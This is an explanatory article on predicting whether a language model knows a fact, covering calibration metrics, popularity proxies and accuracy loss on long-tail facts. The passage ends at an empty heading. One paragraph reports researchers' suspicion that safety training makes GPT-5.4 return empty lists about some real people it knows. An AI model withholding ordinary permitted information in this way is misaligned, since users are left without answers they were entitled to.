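# Predicting whether a language model knows a fact: the shift from popular to long-tail facts

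## Predictors of knowledge and the fall in accuracy on rare facts

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It learns many facts this way and can answer short factual questions from memory. Some of its answers are fluent but made up, and the wording rarely helps a reader tell them from the correct ones. A knowledge-awareness predictor, or predictor for short, is any score that estimates the probability that a model will answer a given question correctly. The score may come from a trained classifier or from the model's own output. Software can use it to decide whether to show an answer or run a search first.

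Language models know much more about famous subjects than about obscure ones. They seldom give a wrong answer to "What is Albert Einstein's birthday?" In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, the same question about the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

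A good predictor would score the first question near one and the second near zero. But developers tend to fit and check predictors on standard sets of trivia questions, which tend to be about well-known subjects like Einstein. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* that questions in TriviaQA, one of these sets, are often about facts with between a hundred and a hundred thousand relevant documents in the training text. A predictor that works on these questions may be badly overconfident on questions about people like Kalai.

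### The kinds of predictor

The simplest predictor is the probability the model assigns to its answer. A model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested whether these probabilities matched the chance of being right in T5, BART and GPT-2. Their answer was "a relatively emphatic no". One reason is that the same fact can be worded in several ways. A model that splits its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington" may identify the right person but give each wording only a moderate probability.

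Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by offering lettered options, and the larger models' probabilities then matched their accuracy well. Later training can make the match worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good agreement before reinforcement learning and worse agreement after it.

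Stated confidence comes from asking the model how sure it is, in words or as a percentage. For a related measure, which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True), the model proposes an answer and is then asked whether that answer is true or false. The score is the probability it gives to "True". This is difficult because models tend to rate their own answers as plausible. Showing the model several of its own answers before it judges one improved the scores.

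Measuring agreement among samples doesn't require the model to assess its own knowledge. The experimenter asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and counts how often the answers match. The three dates for Kalai's birthday all differ, which suggests that the model doesn't know the date. The method can't detect a wrong answer that the model repeats every time, because that answer gets a perfect score.

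In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues also trained a predictor by adding an extra output to the model. This output estimates P(IK), the probability that "I know", from the question, without seeing a proposed answer. Its training target is the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct, so 12 correct answers out of 30 give a target of 0.4. They trained one version only on TriviaQA and tested it on arithmetic, computer code and story completion. It was still useful for ranking questions the model could answer above those it could not, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

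"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" raises the concern that P(IK), like the score from any trained predictor, might reflect how hard a question is for all models rather than what a particular model knows. The paper tested this with two models of roughly equal ability that had been trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, but the effect was small.

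A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an output. Training the probe usually leaves the model unchanged. If the probe uses activations from the end of the question, it can save the computation needed to generate an answer. Activations taken after the answer give the probe more information, because they also reflect the particular name or date the model produced.

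One can also predict whether a model knows a fact from the subject's popularity alone, without examining the model. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) set a popularity cut-off. The system fetched a Wikipedia passage for subjects below the cut-off and let the model answer from memory for the rest. This raised accuracy by up to 10% on their questions and halved the cost of running GPT-3. More sophisticated predictors should at least outperform this baseline.

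### Calibration, discrimination and three ways to score them

A predictor can be judged on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed accuracy. For example, if a well-calibrated predictor gives each of a hundred questions a score of 0.8, the model should get about eighty right. Discrimination is how well the scores rank correctly answered questions above wrongly answered ones. Researchers measure these properties with three standard metrics, which a toy example of ten questions can illustrate.

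Suppose a predictor scores ten questions. It gives five of them a score of 0.9, and the model gets four of those right. It gives the other five a score of 0.3, and the model gets one right. The average score is 0.6, but the base accuracy, the share of all ten questions the model gets right, is 0.5. The predictor is therefore overconfident by 0.1.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean score and accuracy across bins of questions with similar scores, weighted by the number of questions in each bin. Here the mean scores are 0.9 and 0.3 and the accuracies are 0.8 and 0.2, so both gaps are 0.1 and the ECE is 0.1. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions; other bins would give a somewhat different ECE for the same data.

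The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. In the upper five, the four right answers contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one adds 0.81. In the lower five, the right answer adds 0.49 and the four wrong ones contribute 0.09 each. The total over the ten answers is 1.70, so the Brier score is 0.17.

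AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got right has a higher score than a randomly chosen question it got wrong, with a tie counting as half. The toy case has 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 16 pairs, the scores tie in eight, and the wrong answer has the higher score in one, so the AUROC is (16 + 4)/25, or 0.80. Scores with no relation to the outcome would give 0.5.

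Halving every score, to 0.45 and 0.15, keeps the ranking the same, so AUROC stays at 0.80, but the ECE doubles to 0.20 and the Brier score worsens to 0.22. Replacing every score with 0.5 reduces the ECE to zero, because the model gets half the questions right, but the AUROC falls to 0.5 and the predictor is useless for choosing between questions. A claim that a predictor "works" therefore means little without the name of the measure.

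ECE also pools all questions with similar scores, famous and obscure together, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. The error hidden within these pools is called grouping loss. The Brier score has a different problem, which is that it varies with the model's base accuracy. If every question is given the same score, equal to the base accuracy, the Brier score is 0.25 when the model gets half the questions right but about 0.15 when it gets 19% right. The Brier score can therefore be lower on rare facts just because the model is wrong nearly all the time.

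### What can be rare

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). Each part can be rare, and so can the combination.

Kalai's birthday is a common kind of fact about a little-known subject. Other facts are of an uncommon kind but concern a famous subject. For example, in *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford. Few people ask for, or write down, an Oxford college's sister college in Cambridge. GPT-4 answered Balliol, which is another Oxford college; the correct answer is Churchill. The answer itself can also be rare, as when a well-known athlete comes from a village that hardly any other text mentions. Or two familiar names may seldom appear together, which is arguably why GPT-4 failed to connect Trinity with Churchill.

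A model's memory of a fact seems to depend most on how often the subject and answer appear together in its training documents. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents that mention both, such as Dante and Florence, and also counted the documents that mention each one separately. All three counts correlated with accuracy over the full range. But among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the separate counts were unrelated to accuracy, so frequent mentions of a subject don't help if the documents leave out the fact.

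Their counts of relevant documents are rough, because in a hand check of 300 documents, only 33% held enough to answer the question and another 27% held something relevant. To test whether such documents cause a model to know a fact, they trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. Before the second run, they picked 100 TriviaQA questions at each frequency level and deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of any of these questions, about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many such documents and hardly at all on those that had had few, where the model had little knowledge to lose. People who answered questions with the source text in front of them did best on the rarest facts, which suggests that the rare questions are not simply harder.

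Some of the literature uses "long tail" for more than rare facts. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews the definitions in use and includes specialist, cultural and time-bound knowledge along with low-frequency facts. These categories often overlap, but a specialist fact can be very common in its own field, and a fact about last month can be widely reported yet absent from the training text.

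### Stand-ins for popularity

Popularity means how much attention or text an entity or fact attracts. Most studies use a stand-in for how often a fact appears in the training text, because only the developer of a closed model can count this, and counting takes a lot of computation even when the text is open. Kandpal and colleagues needed about three weeks on a 128-core machine to find the entities in 2.1 terabytes of text.

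Mallen and colleagues measured an entity's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views, which are easy to collect. The earlier question set EntityQuestions used backlinks, the number of hyperlinks to an entity's Wikipedia page. Others use Wikidata, the open database that accompanies Wikipedia, and count an entity's sitelinks (its links to Wikipedia editions and sister projects) or the statements in its record. Sun and colleagues group these measures into traffic, such as views and votes, and density, the amount of information recorded about an entity. They note that the two split entities into popular and unpopular somewhat differently.

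The best evidence on how well page views agree with other predictors comes from Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. They used OLMo, a family of models whose whole training text is public, and counted every mention of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in 7.4 trillion tokens. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared page views with two other measures: how often a name occurs in a sample of Wikipedia text, and how many facts in a large graph have the entity as their answer. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures put things in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

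| Measures compared | Compared on | Rank correlation | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-text counts and page views | 2,000 entities, half very rare and half very common | 0.76 | Mozafari and colleagues |
| The same | the 1,000 rare entities | 0.10 | |
| The same | the 1,000 common entities | 0.41 | |
| Page views and Wikipedia text frequency | 35,868 entities | 0.35 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Graph links and Wikipedia text frequency | the same entities | 0.31 | |
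| Graph links and page views | the same entities | 0.24 | |
| Subject–answer counts in five different text collections | TriviaQA questions | 0.87 to 0.97 | Kandpal and colleagues |

The 0.76 correlation overstates how useful page views are, because Mozafari and colleagues kept only the 200 rarest and the 200 most common of 5,000 entities of each type, and almost any sensible measure can tell such extremes apart. The 0.10 probably understates their usefulness a little, because the rare entities differ little among themselves, which leaves less order to find. Still, the correlation was 0.003 for rare people and slightly negative for rare places, so page views can separate famous entities from obscure ones but can hardly rank the obscure ones.

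Zhang and colleagues illustrate the disagreements with ESPN and Dell Technologies, which each have at least fifteen links in the fact graph but occur only once in the sampled Wikipedia text. Counts from different bodies of text agree closely, at least for the kind of fact in TriviaQA. For sorting questions by rarity for a closed model, counting in an open collection of text is better than relying on page views, if the budget allows.

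Combining proxies helps only to a limited extent. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, combined seven statistics about each entity, including page views, sitelinks and Wikipedia article length, with weights for the entity type and the relations in the question. They fitted the weights on the answers of 34 models. On held-out questions, the resulting difficulty estimate had a rank correlation of −0.40 with the models' scores, so it predicted them to some extent but left most of the variation unexplained.

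When a test sorts questions into popularity strata, it groups them by how popular their entities or facts are. If popularity is a noisy proxy for how often a fact appeared in the model's training data, the rare group will contain some facts that appeared often, and the difference in accuracy between groups will look smaller than it is.

### How far accuracy falls

Most studies test rare facts with PopQA, a question set that Mallen and colleagues built in 2022. They drew about 14,000 facts at random from Wikidata, covering 16 relations such as director, occupation and country, and turned each into a question with a fixed template. GPT-3 (davinci-003) answered 35% of the questions correctly. On the 4,000 least popular, its accuracy was 19%, compared with 15% for a 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model. Nearly all the gain from larger models came from questions about popular subjects.

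The relationship between accuracy and popularity depended heavily on the relation being tested. Accuracy rose steadily with popularity for questions about directors. For questions about countries, it was high at every level of popularity and showed no trend in any model, because the name of a person or place often indicates the country. A model can also guess the most common answer when there are few possible answers, as with colours. Grouping questions by popularity counts such questions as rare facts when their subjects are obscure, even though a model may answer them correctly without knowing anything about the subject.

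Kandpal and colleagues found the same trend when they counted relevant training documents instead of page views. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents to more than 55% on those with about ten thousand. Extrapolating the trend, they estimated that a model would need on the order of a quadrillion parameters to reach competitive accuracy on facts with fewer than a hundred documents. Such extrapolations tend to become less reliable over time, and this one assumed the training methods of 2022.

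Sun and colleagues were the first to divide a large benchmark into head, torso and tail, terms now used for the most, moderately and least popular parts of any set. They ranked entities by popularity and cut the list where cumulative popularity reached one third and two thirds of the total, so the head contains very few entities. When popularity is measured by votes on the film site IMDb, more than 99.9% of titles are in the tail. The benchmark's 18,171 questions are split equally among the three parts. Models were allowed to answer "unsure", so wrong answers and refusals are counted separately.

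| Model and part | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Right among those attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3 | 23.3 | 36.4 | 63 |
| GPT-4, torso | 33.4 | 19.7 | 46.9 | 63 |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0 | 15.9 | 65.1 | 54 |
| Llama 2 70B, head | 16.2 | 30.3 | 53.5 | 35 |
| Llama 2 70B, torso | 13.2 | 33.0 | 53.8 | 29 |
| Llama 2 70B, tail | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 | 14 |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. GPT-4's rate of correct answers on tail questions was less than half its rate on head questions. But it declined tail questions far more often, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell only from 63% to 54%. Llama 2 declined at nearly the same rate regardless of the fact's popularity, and its accuracy on attempted questions fell from 35% to 14%. The same loss of knowledge can therefore give a predictor a different task, depending on whether the model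 has already declined the questions it cannot answer.

Rare relations lowered accuracy less than rare subjects did. On the general-knowledge part of the benchmark, GPT-4 answered 42.9% of questions with common relations correctly and 36.8% of those with rare ones. ChatGPT did better on rare relations, with 22.3% correct compared with 18.6% on common ones. Thirteen of the sixteen models did worse on rare relations, often by a percentage point or two.

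### Accuracy by popularity in newer models

These models are old, and the newer results are more mixed. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) uses prompts that ask for longer texts about entities of known popularity. It gives GPT-5 factuality scores between 0.74 and 0.88 for head entities and between 0.50 and 0.63 for tail entities. GPT-5's scores fell slightly less than those of the smaller models, but the drop is still large.

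In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list everything they know about an entity, as short statements, and checked the lists against Wikipedia and up to twenty web documents. Precision is the share of a model's statements that these sources support. Recall is the share of the facts in the sources that the model's list covers. In June 2026 they tested three models on 200 entities in each of three popularity groups. They used the number of Wikidata statements about an entity as a proxy for its popularity, grouping entities with fewer than 20, 20 to 49, and 50 or more statements.

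| Model | Precision: low, middle, high popularity | Recall: low, middle, high popularity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.757, 0.745, 0.792 | 0.242, 0.285, 0.387 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.512, 0.510, 0.630 | 0.264, 0.277, 0.362 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.511, 0.533, 0.542 | 0.075, 0.059, 0.081 |

For GPT-5.4, the loss on less popular entities is almost entirely in recall. Its precision differs by 3.5 points between the low and high groups, which could be due to chance with a thousand statements per group. DeepSeek V3.2 loses both precision and recall, mostly between the high and middle groups. Llama 4 Scout's recall is so low in every group that popularity makes little difference.

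The prompts probably explain much of why precision holds up for GPT-5.4 when GPT-5's factuality fell so far in RiDiC. Giordano and Razniewski told the models to return an empty list for a subject they did not know and to expect only five or ten facts for less popular ones, so a model could state only what it was sure of. A model asked a particular question does not have that choice, and the fall in recall is then the better guide to how it will perform. The two benchmarks also define rare entities differently. Every entity in Giordano and Razniewski's set has a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and ten or more Wikidata statements, so even their low-popularity group is well above the true tail.

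The researchers also tested the models on a hundred entities that do not exist, including a Valdora Strait and an underground railway for Dresden, for which the right response is an empty list. GPT-5.4 produced statements for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. On a separate set of a hundred real people, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32. The researchers suspect that safety training makes it withhold what it knows about some people. If so, its low recall on this set does not mean that it has little knowledge of them.

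Robertson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure in responses to prompts that ask for a short account of an entity, including three given facts. In the first, the response does not match the entity at all. In the second, it describes the right entity but gets some of the three facts wrong or omits them. Excluding refusals, the first kind occurred in 55% of responses from models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and 12% of those from the large commercial models. Failures on the requested facts fell much less. GPT-5 missed the entity in 8% of its responses and the requested facts in 24% of cases. The strongest models' remaining failures are therefore mostly on details about entities they recognise, which is a problem for any predictor that responds to recognition.

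### Why facts seen once go wrong

Kalai and colleagues offer a statistical argument for why models should be error-prone on long-tail facts. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's. If the training text never gave a person's birthday, the model can only decline to answer or guess, and a guess is wrong 364 times in 365. How often a model errs therefore depends on how often it is asked about facts that were missing from its training text.

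Nobody can count missing facts directly, but a method for estimating them goes back to Alan Turing. When items are drawn at random, the fraction of draws whose item has appeared exactly once estimates the chance that the next draw will be something new. For example, if a birdwatcher has logged a hundred birds and twenty of them are the only one of their species so far, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%.

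Kalai and colleagues call the same fraction in training data the singleton rate. It is the number of questions that appear exactly once with a real answer, divided by the number N of training examples. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at one particular threshold. With a singleton rate of 20% and a hundred million training examples, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so the model must err on at least 18% of questions, minus δ. With a million examples, the third term rises to about 0.12, which makes the guarantee much weaker. The usual training objective for a base model, which is a model trained only to predict text, pushes δ towards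 zero.

The theorem establishes that in a domain where many facts appear only once in the training text, a calibrated base model has to make many mistakes, even if every sentence in that text is true. It does not prove that a model forgets what it has seen once, because it uses the facts seen once only to estimate how many never appeared. The same theorem includes a learning method whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate. The bound does not hold for a model that declines when it has no answer, and it may not hold for one whose later training has upset its calibration.

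The argument also holds only for facts that do not follow a pattern. Country questions in PopQA do follow one, because a name can be a clue to the country, and accuracy on these questions did not depend on popularity.

There is some evidence that models really do lack the rare facts they get wrong. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines wrong answers to which a model had given a probability of at least 0.95, and reports where the first token of the correct answer ranked in the model's whole vocabulary. For Mistral-7B, the correct token had a median rank of 6 on TriviaQA questions and 42 on PopQA questions, which cover rarer facts. In about a third of the PopQA cases, it was not among the first hundred. When a model is confidently wrong about a rare fact, checking its next few choices would therefore often fail to find the correct answer.

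### A case where frequency hardly matters

Rarity does not always predict error well. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on reading hospital discharge summaries and assigning each medical term its code in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical concepts. When the models had no search tool, between 11% and 19% of the codes they produced did not exist in the current US edition. A concept's frequency, estimated from 100,000 discharge summaries, had a correlation of −0.039 with the rate of invented codes, which is statistically significant but accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation. The frequency of the exact wording in the notes had no significant relation to invented codes.

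The task differs from a short factual question in ways that may explain the result. An answer counts as invented only if the code does not exist, so a real code for the wrong disease is not counted as invented. Frequency in hospital notes is also a doubtful stand-in for frequency in training text. Doctors often write "hypertension", but its code may seldom appear next to the word on the web, and a model would have to remember that pairing. Born and colleagues also used a correlation that measures linear relationships, and a few very common concepts can mask a trend among the rest. Using ranks or logarithms might have shown a stronger correlation.

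## When lower accuracy makes a calibrated predictor overconfident

A developer can fit a predictor on questions about famous subjects and check that its average score matches the model's accuracy there. The usual argument that the predictor will be overconfident on rare facts has two premises: the model's accuracy is lower on rare facts, and the predictor's average score falls by less than the accuracy does. If both are true, the average score must be higher than the accuracy on rare facts. For example, if accuracy falls from 80% to 20% while the average score falls only from 0.80 to 0.64, the predictor is overconfident by 0.44.

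Accuracy does fall for most kinds of fact, but the premise about scores needs more support. Badhe and colleagues describe a proposed law under which error rates rise steadily as popularity falls, while the model's confidence doesn't fall in proportion. But a predictor is meant to give low scores to questions the model will get wrong, so if the tail contains more of them, a good predictor's average score should fall too. Whether it falls enough to match the drop in accuracy depends on what else changes between the head and the tail. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of change, called covariate shift, label shift and concept shift.

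### Covariate shift: the same features mean the same chance

A predictor's features are its inputs, such as activations or token probabilities. Under covariate shift, tail questions have a different mix of features from popular questions, but popular and tail questions with the same features have the same chance of a correct answer.

Suppose a predictor gives only two scores: 0.94 to questions that the language model gets right 94% of the time, and 0.50 to questions that it gets right half the time. If a much larger share of tail questions get the low score, but the model's accuracy at each score is unchanged, then the average score falls exactly as far as accuracy and the predictor stays calibrated. The argument for overconfidence fails in this case because it assumes that scores fall less than accuracy.

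Even if every tail question had the low score, accuracy would fall only to 50%, as long as the model still answered half of the low-score questions correctly. If accuracy on the tail is 20%, a change in the mix of scores can't be the whole explanation.

A predictor calibrated on the head can become miscalibrated under covariate shift if it does not capture how the chance of a correct answer depends on the features. *Shift Happens* (2021) makes the general point that covariate shift can harm a classifier that is not the best possible one. For instance, the low-scoring head questions might be an even mixture of questions the model gets right 80% of the time and questions it gets right 20% of the time. A score of 0.50 is correct for the mixture, but giving both kinds of question the same score creates grouping loss. If the tail consists mostly of the harder kind, that score is much too high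 there and the predictor is overconfident, even though the model's chance of answering each question correctly has not changed.

The predictor's overconfidence therefore depends on whether its score reflects what makes the new questions hard. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a score threshold for answering on easy questions and applied it to hard ones. The threshold blocked every hard question when the model's own score defined difficulty. When a different model's score defined it, some hard questions passed the threshold, and the measured risk for a Qwen model was 0.233, well above the intended limit. Popularity is more like the different model's score, because it comes from outside the predictor.

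### Label shift: the same scores among right and wrong answers

Under label shift, the proportion of right answers changes, but the distribution of scores within each group, right and wrong, stays the same. In the standard example, a pneumonia outbreak, people with pneumonia cough as often as before, but a person with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia.

In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) say that covariate shift suits predicting effects from causes, and label shift suits predicting causes from effects, as when a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. A subject's popularity helps determine whether the model learned the fact, so a predictor based on popularity is closer to covariate shift. Low token probabilities are more like a symptom of not knowing the fact, so label shift is the more natural starting assumption for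 them. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of label shift on a score. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so an accuracy of 80% means odds of 4. For a score s and base accuracy a,

odds of a right answer given s = [P(s | right) / P(s | wrong)] × [a / (1 − a)]

Under label shift, the first bracket is the same on the head and the tail. It therefore cancels when one divides the tail's equation by the head's, which leaves

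tail odds given s = head odds given s × (tail base odds / head base odds)

The odds implied by every score must be multiplied by the same number, the ratio of the base odds.

Suppose the predictor gives a high score to 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong answers, and the model correctly answers 80% of questions about popular facts and 20% of questions about long-tail facts. The table shows the results for a thousand questions of each kind.

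| | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| High score, right answer | 640 | 160 |
| High score, wrong answer | 40 | 160 |
| Low score, right answer | 160 | 40 |
| Low score, wrong answer | 160 | 640 |
| Accuracy at a high score | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy at a low score | 0.50 | 0.06 |

A developer who calibrates on the head will set "high" to 0.94 and "low" to 0.50. On the tail, the correct values are 0.50 for "high" and 0.06 for "low". The average prediction there is 0.32 × 0.94 + 0.68 × 0.50 = 0.64, but the accuracy is 0.20. A rule that shows every answer with a score above 0.9 would be wrong 6% of the time on the head and 50% of the time on the tail.

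The predictor ranks answers equally well on the head and the tail. On both, the right answer scores higher than the wrong one in 64% of pairs and ties with it in 32%, so AUROC is 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80. Checking only AUROC would therefore not reveal the overconfidence.

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) derives a formula for comparing models of different accuracy that also applies to two groups of questions. If μ₁ is the average score of right answers and μ₀ the average score of wrong ones, then

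overconfidence = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

In the example, μ₁ is 0.85 and μ₀ is 0.59, so overconfidence is about 0.59 − 0.74a, where a is accuracy. This is zero at the head's accuracy of 0.80 and 0.44 at the tail's accuracy of 0.20. The average score falls by only 2.6 points for every ten points that accuracy falls, because the gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers, μ₁ − μ₀, is only 0.26. The average score would fall as much as accuracy only if that gap were 1, with every right answer scoring 1 and every wrong answer scoring 0. So under label shift, a fall in accuracy makes every calibrated predictor overconfident unless it is perfect.

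### Re-estimating base accuracy

Label shift is also easy to correct, because only the base accuracy has changed. In the example, the base odds are 4 on the head and 1/4 on the tail, a ratio of 1/16. Multiplying by this ratio changes the odds for the high score from 16 to 1, a probability of 0.50, and the odds for the low score from 1 to 1/16, a probability of 0.06. Both probabilities match the true values. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) illustrates the same correction on simulated data, where one of two classes grows from 50% to 80% of cases. The uncorrected probabilities are clearly miscalibrated, while the corrected ones are almost perfectly calibrated, even when the class proportions are estimated.

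The most direct way to estimate the model's base accuracy on long-tail facts is to check a sample of its answers by hand. If the true accuracy is 20%, checking 100 answers gives a standard error of four percentage points.

The developer can also estimate it without checking any tail answers. In the example, 32% of tail questions get a high score. If the tail's accuracy is a, this share should equal 0.80a + 0.20(1 − a). Solving for a gives

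a = (0.32 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.20

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lipton and colleagues generalise it to any number of classes and prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the samples grow. The scores don't have to be calibrated, but they must differ between right and wrong answers, because otherwise the denominator is zero.

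A small denominator makes the estimate noisy. With 500 unchecked tail questions, the standard error in the example is about 3.5 points, the same as from checking about 130 answers by hand. If 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones got a high score, the standard error would be about 22 points, too large for the estimate to be useful. Both figures assume that the developer knows the two rates exactly. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used this kind of correction to compare an automatic scorer's results in two test conditions. The correction reduced the difference from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points, and the uncertainty was then too large to distinguish the difference from zero.

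*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) recommends an older method that alternates between correcting the scores using a guess at the base accuracy and taking the average corrected score as the next guess. In the example, the guesses start at the head's 0.80, then run 0.64, 0.49, 0.39 and settle at 0.20. The method needs calibrated scores but no labels from the new data. In the paper's image classification experiments, the best results came from first calibrating on held-out data from the original source, with a form of calibration that removes systematic bias towards any one class.

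*Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) trains a second model to infer the rough type of a group from a few of its unlabelled questions and output an adjustment to the scores. This method doesn't assume label shift, but the second model must be trained on groups that resemble the new one.

None of these corrections gives the model more right answers. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), which studies rare-disease diagnosis, points out that base accuracy limits how many questions a system can answer reliably. If base accuracy is p and at least a fraction τ of the system's answers must be right, it can answer at most p/τ of the questions, however good its ranking. With a base accuracy of 20% and a required accuracy of 50%, the limit is 40% of questions. For the smaller models on the rarest diseases, the limit at the same required accuracy was between 1.5% and 9.2%.

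### How well the repair works in practice

Tests on real predictors are less encouraging than the simulation. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) studied a predictor that uses the early steps of a coding agent's work to predict whether the agent will succeed. Cao trained it on nine agents and tested it on a tenth, rotating through all ten. Cao then applied the odds correction with the true base rates, so there was no error from estimating them. On confident predictions of success, the correction reduced average overconfidence only from 0.019 to 0.017. For GPT-5 mini, overconfidence fell from 0.19 to 0.14.

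The correction lowered the average on confident predictions of failure from 0.106 to 0.042, mostly by fixing one extreme case. The 0.106 includes 25 predictions about Gemini 3 Pro, an agent that succeeded at every test task. Without them, the average was already about 0.04 before the correction. The correction did little for the other agents, whose errors must have a different cause.

Adjustment worked better in *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026), which tested classifiers that label the emotion in a text. When the classifiers were moved from one dataset to another, their average excess Brier score was 0.112. Adjusting for how common each emotion was in the two datasets halved this to 0.055, and fitting the size of the adjustment to labelled data from the new dataset reduced it to 0.031. The two-step method without labels raised it slightly, from 0.112 to 0.122. The fitted adjustment removed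 nearly all of the excess for one pair of datasets but left 0.081 of 0.191 for another.

This suggests that base rates are often a large part of the problem, but that estimating them without labels is risky. Suppose that in the worked example, 40% of wrong answers on the tail get a high score instead of 20%. Then 48% of all tail answers get a high score, and the formula gives a base accuracy of 47%, although the true figure is still 20%. Every corrected score is then much too high. If the developer instead checks some answers and learns that the true accuracy is 20%, the average corrected score is 0.27, which is still too high but much closer. When there is any doubt that label shift holds, a few dozen checked answers are probably more useful than thousands of unchecked ones.

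### Concept shift: the same features mean something else

The variation just described is a mild case of concept shift, in which the relation between the features and correctness changes in some unknown way. It worsens calibration and also lowers AUROC from 0.80 to 0.70. Concept shift could arise if a high score partly reflects the model's familiarity with the subject. For popular facts, a model that is familiar with the subject usually knows the fact too, but it can recognise a subject without knowing a rare fact about it.

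*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) finds a further weakness in predictors trained on labelled examples: they learn which kinds of question are easy for the model, and this knowledge doesn't transfer to new kinds. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which needs no training, did at least as well on familiar kinds of question and much better on new ones.

But token probabilities can also fail badly. In "One Score, Two Decisions", the average log-probability from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.79 on less rare diseases and 0.36 on the rarest. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones, so a system that used this score to decide when to answer would have favoured wrong answers. The same model's stated confidence ranked its answers on the rarest diseases very well, with an AUROC of 0.905, but the expected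 calibration error of that confidence rose from 0.42 to 0.73. A model can therefore have one score that fails only in calibration and another that also fails in ranking, even on the same questions.

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse on medical questions. The score was the gap in probability between the model's two most likely options. On standard licensing-exam questions, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters was right 72.2% of the time and the score's AUROC was 0.781. On specialist questions, accuracy was 14.8% and AUROC was 0.506, almost no better than chance. The best AUROC after several corrections, including reweighting by how much each question resembled the exam questions, was 0.507. This is expected, because multiplying all the odds by a constant leaves the order of the scores unchanged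 and so can't improve the ranking.

The format probably explains part of the collapse. Each specialist question has ten options, so random guessing would get 10% right. If the model guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, nearly two thirds of its right answers would be lucky guesses, and no score could distinguish those from unlucky ones. Lucky guesses are much rarer when a model must produce a name or date from memory. She and colleagues also tested five newer models, using stated confidence. The best of them on the specialist questions, Qwen3.7-Plus, got 57.5% right, far more than luck could explain. Its AUROC still fell from 0.869 on the exam questions to 0.614 on the specialist ones.

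### Reversion to the training average

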